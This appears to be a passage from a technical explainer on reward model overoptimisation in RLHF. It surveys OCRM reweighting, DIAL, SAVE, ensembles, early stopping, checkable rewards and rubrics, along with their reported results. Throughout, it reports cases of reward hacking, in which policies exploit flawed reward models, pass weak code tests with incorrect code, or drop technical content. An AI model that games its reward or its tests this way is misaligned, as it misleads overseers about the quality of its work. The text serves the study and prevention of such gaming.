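The raters' preferences don't appear in the weight because they are the same whichever model wrote the pair. The two language models supply all four probabilities, so the calculation needs no new answers or labels. It requires that the SFT model could write any answer the policy writes. Language models meet this condition in principle, since they give every token a probability above zero, but a real dataset may contain no answers of the kind the policy now tends to write.

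The straight-line reward model from earlier, where true quality peaks at two examples, shows both the benefit and the drawback of reweighting. Suppose the SFT model writes zero examples 45% of the time, one example 45%, three examples 5% and four examples 5%. Ordinary fitting gives the line an upward slope of about 0.4. If the policy now writes three examples half the time and four the other half, pairs of those answers get a weight of (0.5/0.05)², or 100, and all other pairs get zero. The slope becomes −3, which is correct for the new answers. But the slope now depends entirely on the pairs that compare three examples with four, and only about 50 of 10,000 labelled pairs do.

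This loss of usable data grows quickly as the policy drifts. The average weight is always 1, but for a given prompt the average squared weight is C⁴, where C is the amplification factor in Tang and colleagues' error bound. This means n weighted labels provide roughly as much information as n/C⁴ ordinary ones. C is at least e^(KL/2), and PPO often moves a policy by tens of nats. Even at a divergence of 5 nats, 100,000 weighted labels provide only as much information as fewer than five ordinary ones.

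A common compromise is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1 keeps the full correction, and a power of 0 gives ordinary unweighted fitting. Powers in between make the estimate more stable but correct only part of the mismatch.

### Off-policy corrected reward modeling

Ackermann and colleagues used this idea in a training method called off-policy corrected reward modeling (OCRM). After a long stretch of reinforcement learning, OCRM refits the reward model on the original labels, weighted for the current policy. Training then continues from that policy, with the KL penalty measured from it instead of from the SFT model. OCRM also resets PPO's value function, a network that estimates how much reward to expect.

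The researchers first demonstrated the method on a two-dimensional problem. Each answer was a point in a square, the true reward was a bumpy surface over the square, and the starting policy was a cloud of points around the centre. The reward model had only four hidden units, too few to represent the whole surface. It ranked points from the starting cloud well, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved, and the policy's true reward rose and then declined. Refitting the reward model with full weights every 200,000 samples made it accurate near the policy's new position. After three rounds, the policy was close to the best possible.

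They then trained language models to summarise Reddit posts and answer short chatbot requests. They used a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters to label 278,496 pairs of answers from each SFT model and to measure how often the trained policy beat the reference answers in the dataset.

| Policy and task | Ordinary training | OCRM, one refit | OCRM, two refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
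| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for ordinary training and 1.7 for two refits. The other rows come from single runs. The gains were much larger for summaries than for chatbot answers. The win rate also rose, from 57.0% to 70.4%, when GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model, supplied the labels and the verdicts. In one timed comparison, OCRM took 653 minutes and ordinary PPO took 549.

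Ackermann and colleagues also tested a rival method in which the policy writes new answers and an automatic step labels the largest group of answers with the same meaning as better than the rest. This method averaged 57.1% on the Pythia 1B summaries, below ordinary PPO, and its results varied widely between runs.

### How much the weights contribute

OCRM changes several things at once, so the researchers repeated the Pythia 1B summary experiment with some of the changes left out. They ran each version once.

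| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with value function reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with new KL reference | 67.5% |
| OCRM, one refit | 68.6% |
| OCRM, two refits | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. This lets the policy move further from the SFT model, much as a weaker penalty would. Weakening the penalty in ordinary PPO also helped, although no setting matched OCRM. The remaining 4.2 points could come from the refitted reward models, but runs vary by 2 or 3 points, so a single comparison can't establish this.

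Even if the refits help, the weights may contribute little. In the main language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues used a form of the weight that cannot exceed 10, then raised it to the power 0.001. The result cannot exceed 1.0023, so no comparison could gain more than about 0.2% in weight. A comparison would lose half its weight only if it became about e^693 times less likely under the current policy. The refit therefore weighted the old comparisons almost equally.

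The researchers describe this power as roughly averaging the probability ratios over the tokens in an answer. For two answers of 106 tokens each, averaging would require a power of about 0.005, so the weights they used were closer to uniform than an average would make them. They also tried powers up to 0.03, and win rates ranged from 70.0% to 74.4% with no clear trend, compared with 64.4% for PPO. If reweighting were the main cause of the gain, one might expect a thirtyfold change in the power to matter more, although the extra variance from larger powers could hide the benefit.

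Refitting could also help because reward models trained on the same labels can make different errors by chance, as Eisenstein and colleagues found. A policy that has learned to exploit one reward model may lose its advantage when a refitted one replaces it, regardless of the weights used in the refit. A run with the new KL reference, the resets, and refits that use exactly equal weights would separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't include one. The two-dimensional demonstration is good evidence that importance weighting can work. The language-model results are good evidence that the whole procedure works, but weak evidence that the weights contribute to the improvement.

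### Matching new answers to old ones

Importance weighting uses only already labelled answers. Like MetaRM, DIAL (Domain Invariant Alignment for Language) also uses unlabelled answers from the current policy. Wu and Choudhury designed DIAL for any case where labels exist for one kind of text but not another (*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, 2025).

DIAL adds a second output, called a critic, to the reward model. Training repeats three steps:

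1. The critic learns to distinguish labelled old answers from unlabelled new ones, using the reward model's internal representations.
2. The reward model changes its representations to make the two groups harder to distinguish.
3. The reward model also learns to predict the old preference labels from those representations.

Similarity therefore replaces new human labels as the signal. A new answer gets a high score if its representation is close to those of old answers that raters liked.

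Wu and Choudhury mostly tested DIAL on changes other than policy drift. With labels only in English, DIAL raised accuracy on Korean legal advice from 60% to 68%, close to the 69% achieved with Korean labels. With ten labelled examples and 130,000 unlabelled ones, it raised average accuracy on a safety dataset from 84.5% to 92.0%. It helped much less when the two kinds of text differed more. For a model trained on fragments of student essays, DIAL raised the correlation with human grades for whole essays from 0.52 to 0.58, whereas training on graded essays gave 0.86.

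DIAL was also tested once during RLHF. A 2-billion-parameter policy trained on 227 prompts, some of which only sounded dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. For each prompt, the correct behaviour was either to help or to refuse. After each pass through the prompts, DIAL adapted the reward model to the policy's latest answers. Averaged over three runs, the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on a separate evaluation set. But recognising a refusal is much easier than judging whether a technical explanation is complete.

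DIAL can go wrong by matching the wrong answers. Wu and Choudhury give the example of a reward model that learns to pick the odd one out from lists of fruit containing one vegetable, and must then do the same with lists of vegetables containing one fruit. The model could represent fruit and vegetables similarly and still learn the useless rule "not fruit". In their tests with such lists, DIAL still raised average accuracy from 32% to 56%, where guessing would give 20%.

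When the policy improves, matching the representations of early and later answers exactly will inevitably match some correct later answers with wrong early ones. In the earlier example of a stale reward model, 60% of the early answers and 85% of the later ones were correct. Suppose the reward model separates right from wrong perfectly among the early answers. If the two sets of representations matched exactly, it would score 40% of the later answers as wrong. Only 15% of them are wrong, so at least 25% of the later answers would be correct but scored as wrong.

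### Learning from the reward model's own scores

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) goes further with SAVE, a method that uses the reward model itself to label the new answers. SAVE adds an output that predicts the average score of the policy's answers to each prompt. The policy then writes 16 answers, and SAVE labels those that score above the predicted average as good and those below it as bad. The reward model trains on these labels, which moves the good answers' scores further above the average and the bad answers' scores further below it. The policy then trains on the updated scores.

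SAVE ignores answers whose scores are too close to the predicted average to classify. At the start of training, a score must differ from that average by at least ln 3, or about 1.1. This threshold falls to zero halfway through training.

Comparing each answer's score with a predicted average avoids some false preferences. In one example, the task was to name the topic of a passage about early colour film. The policy's answers included "Color cinematography" (7.47) and "Color motion-picture photography" (7.72). Both are right, and both scored well above the predicted average of 5.38, so SAVE classed both as good. A simpler method that pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest would have taught the reward model to prefer one wording over the other.

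The reward model's mistakes can become its training data. In the straight-line example, the early reward model gives 9 points to an answer with three examples and 12 to one with four. If the policy writes them equally often, the average is 10.5, and both answers clear the initial threshold. SAVE would then raise the score for four examples and lower the score for three, although raters prefer three 95% of the time. The paper's theoretical argument assumes that the training loss rises when the policy produces answers that the reward model scores wrongly. Here the reward model scores the worse answer 3 points higher, so each part of the loss is only 0.20, compared with 0.69 if it scored both answers at the average.

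SAVE produced small gains. A 3-billion-parameter reward model initially averaged 76.0 on six benchmarks. It reached 77.3 after training with answers from one policy and 76.7 with answers from another. Further training on existing preference data, with no new answers, gave 76.4. Replacing the learned prediction of the average score with the actual average score of the sampled answers lowered the result to about 69, so the method seems sensitive to such details.

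They also used the improved reward model to train a new policy. It won 54.2% of length-adjusted comparisons with GPT-5.2, while a policy trained with the original reward model won 51.7%. On a harder set of requests, the win rates were 33.9% and 30.2%. A language model judged both tests, and the study had no human judges. The six benchmarks use fixed answers, so they don't measure the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers.

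### Combining several reward models

A different approach is to accept that any reward model will make mistakes on new answers and to use several at once. An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, usually trained on the same labels with different random seeds. There are three common ways to combine the scores:

- the average
- the lowest score
- the average minus a penalty for disagreement, such as half the variance

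Suppose five reward models score one answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all score another 2.5. The first answer has the higher average, 3 to 2.5, because one model overrates it. Using the lowest score instead ranks the second answer higher, 2.5 to 2. Penalising variance does the same. The first answer's scores have a variance of 4, and the penalty lowers its total from 3 to 1, while the second answer has no variance and stays at 2.5.

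In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested these rules with a gold reward model and reversed a quarter of its labels to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, averaging five reward models still led to overoptimisation, but the two cautious rules did not. The ensembles' final gold scores were about 75% higher than the typical score with a single reward model. With PPO, the cautious rules prevented overoptimisation when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01, while a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the policy's final quality.

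Tests with human labels were less encouraging. Eisenstein and colleagues used best-of-n sampling to choose summaries and a larger reward model to judge them. Summaries chosen with a single reward model beat the SFT model's 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five reward models that differed only in fine-tuning, and to 90% with an ensemble whose members also differed in pretraining. During reinforcement learning, ensembles made overoptimisation less common but did not eliminate it.

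The remaining failures came from errors that all members of the ensemble shared. When the researchers trained a policy for helpfulness, the share of answers containing a list rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly half. Training on human preferences doubled the length of summaries. Rewarding summaries for being supported by the source text made them shorter, with fewer numbers. An omitted figure can't contradict the source, so every member rewarded leaving figures out. A reward for accuracy therefore removed technical content, with no preference for simple language involved.

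Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much averaging can help. If J reward models have errors with the same variance and an average correlation of ρ, then

variance of the average error = variance of one model's error × [1/J + (1 − 1/J) × ρ]

The first term shrinks as the ensemble grows, but the second approaches the correlation ρ. In one of their tests, four models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which implies that ρ was about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

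Disagreement between reward models can't reveal an error they all share. If they all score an answer two points higher, it may be that much better, or they may all be overrating it. Only outside evidence, such as an answer key or an expert's judgement, can show which.

Afrin and Shihab had a very small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, then used five reward models to choose one answer per problem. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, and an exact answer checker would have found one for that share. Choosing by the five models' average score gave a correct answer for 10% of all the problems, against 7.5% for the best single reward model. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not beat the average by a statistically significant margin.

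Weight averaging is an alternative that takes less compute because it averages the reward models' parameters into one model, which the policy trains against. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), it makes scores more reliable on unfamiliar answers. Ramé and colleagues, who introduced the technique for reward models in *WARM* (2024), found that a policy trained this way beat one trained with a single unaveraged reward model 79.4% of the time, as judged by a language model. But averaging works well only if the models start from the same pretrained network. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this rules out the more varied ensembles that did best in their tests. Averaging also can't remove an error that all the models share.

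### Stopping before quality falls

Early stopping requires no change to the reward model. Developers save checkpoints during training and keep the one whose answers are best by a measure other than the reward model's score. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping sooner, so either method can partly replace the other.

The method also applies to DPO. In their summarisation experiments, Ackermann and colleagues found that DPO and a weighted variant got worse after 100,000 training samples, so they stopped training both at that point. They suspected overfitting to the training prompts but did not test this.

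It is hard to know when to stop training, because the reward model's score usually keeps rising even after quality starts to fall. Human comparisons of checkpoints can help, and they take fewer labels than retraining the reward model. But with 500 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a small decline is easy to miss. A second reward model costs less than human comparisons but may share the first one's errors.

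A single measure of overall quality can also hide the loss of technical content. In the earlier example of raters who favour simple answers, their approval would rise throughout training while the share of technical answers fell from 50% to 31%. Stopping halfway would keep more technical answers, but a developer who looked only at approval would see no reason to stop. Detecting the loss requires separately testing each checkpoint's answers for mechanisms, quantities and conditions.

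DeepSeek used a learned preference reward only briefly when it trained R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. According to the company's 2025 report, preference rewards were active only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek warns that using these rewards for more steps could lead the model to exploit them. In one example from the report, the score from a helpfulness reward model rose during training while performance on competitive programming problems fell.

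### Rewards that a program can check

DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for most of R1's training on reasoning. A program checked final math answers against a key and ran code against tests. DeepSeek said it avoided a learned reward model for R1-Zero, an earlier version trained without preference rewards, because the policy might exploit the reward model during large-scale training, and retraining it would take more compute and complicate the process.

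A check of this kind remains accurate on final answers when the policy's style changes, and an answer doesn't score higher for being easier to read. Where technical content can be put in a checkable form, such as a number with its unit or a working function, the check keeps it from being lost when raters would prefer to leave it out.

The protection covers only what the program checks. A correct final number can follow a wrong explanation, and incorrect code can pass weak tests, as Wen and colleagues showed in an experiment that used only the two easiest tests. A policy rewarded only for final answers also has no incentive to explain the mechanism to a reader.

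Methods designed for problems with checkable answers may work poorly on open-ended ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues compared SAVE with PRIME, which normally uses verifiable results to train a reward model alongside the policy. On open-ended requests, PRIME lowered one policy's length-adjusted win rate from 50.0% to 43.4%, and its win rate on the harder set from 31.9% to 22.7%. They attribute these drops to the lack of clearly right and wrong answers in such tasks.

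### Rubrics

A rubric extends checking to answers that have no single correct form. It lists what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain, and a person or a language model marks each item separately. A rubric for the salt question might look like this:

| Criterion | Points available | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower freezing point | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| How dissolved ions hinder refreezing | 2 | 0 | 2 |
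| Limit for road salt of about −21 °C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Easy for a general reader to follow | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 2 | 5 |

The original raters preferred A 70% of the time, but B scores clearly higher under this rubric. Readability counts, but it can't outweigh both the mechanism and the limit. The third criterion gives the actual temperature, so an answer with an invented figure gets no points on that criterion. A looser criterion, such as "mentions a temperature limit", would give that answer points.

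*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) tested this approach on medical and scientific questions, comparing it with a language model that gave each answer one overall rating. The best version of the approach scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so part of the larger gain may come from training and testing in the same way. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so its smaller gain is more convincing evidence of better technical knowledge.

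With a rubric, the person who writes the criteria needs the expertise, instead of the rater. If the writer doesn't know that road salt stops working in severe cold, the rubric will give no credit for mentioning it, and a reward for short answers could then teach the policy to leave it out. The summaries that lost their numbers suggest giving points for including the important quantities as well as for avoiding errors.

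The rubric must also suit the reader. Answer A is better for someone who wants a one-line explanation for a child, but the rubric above would train the model to give them B. A language model used as the grader can also misjudge unfamiliar answers, and the policy can learn to exploit its mistakes. Narrow criteria make those mistakes easier to find, because an expert can check a claim about −21 °C more easily than a score for overall quality.
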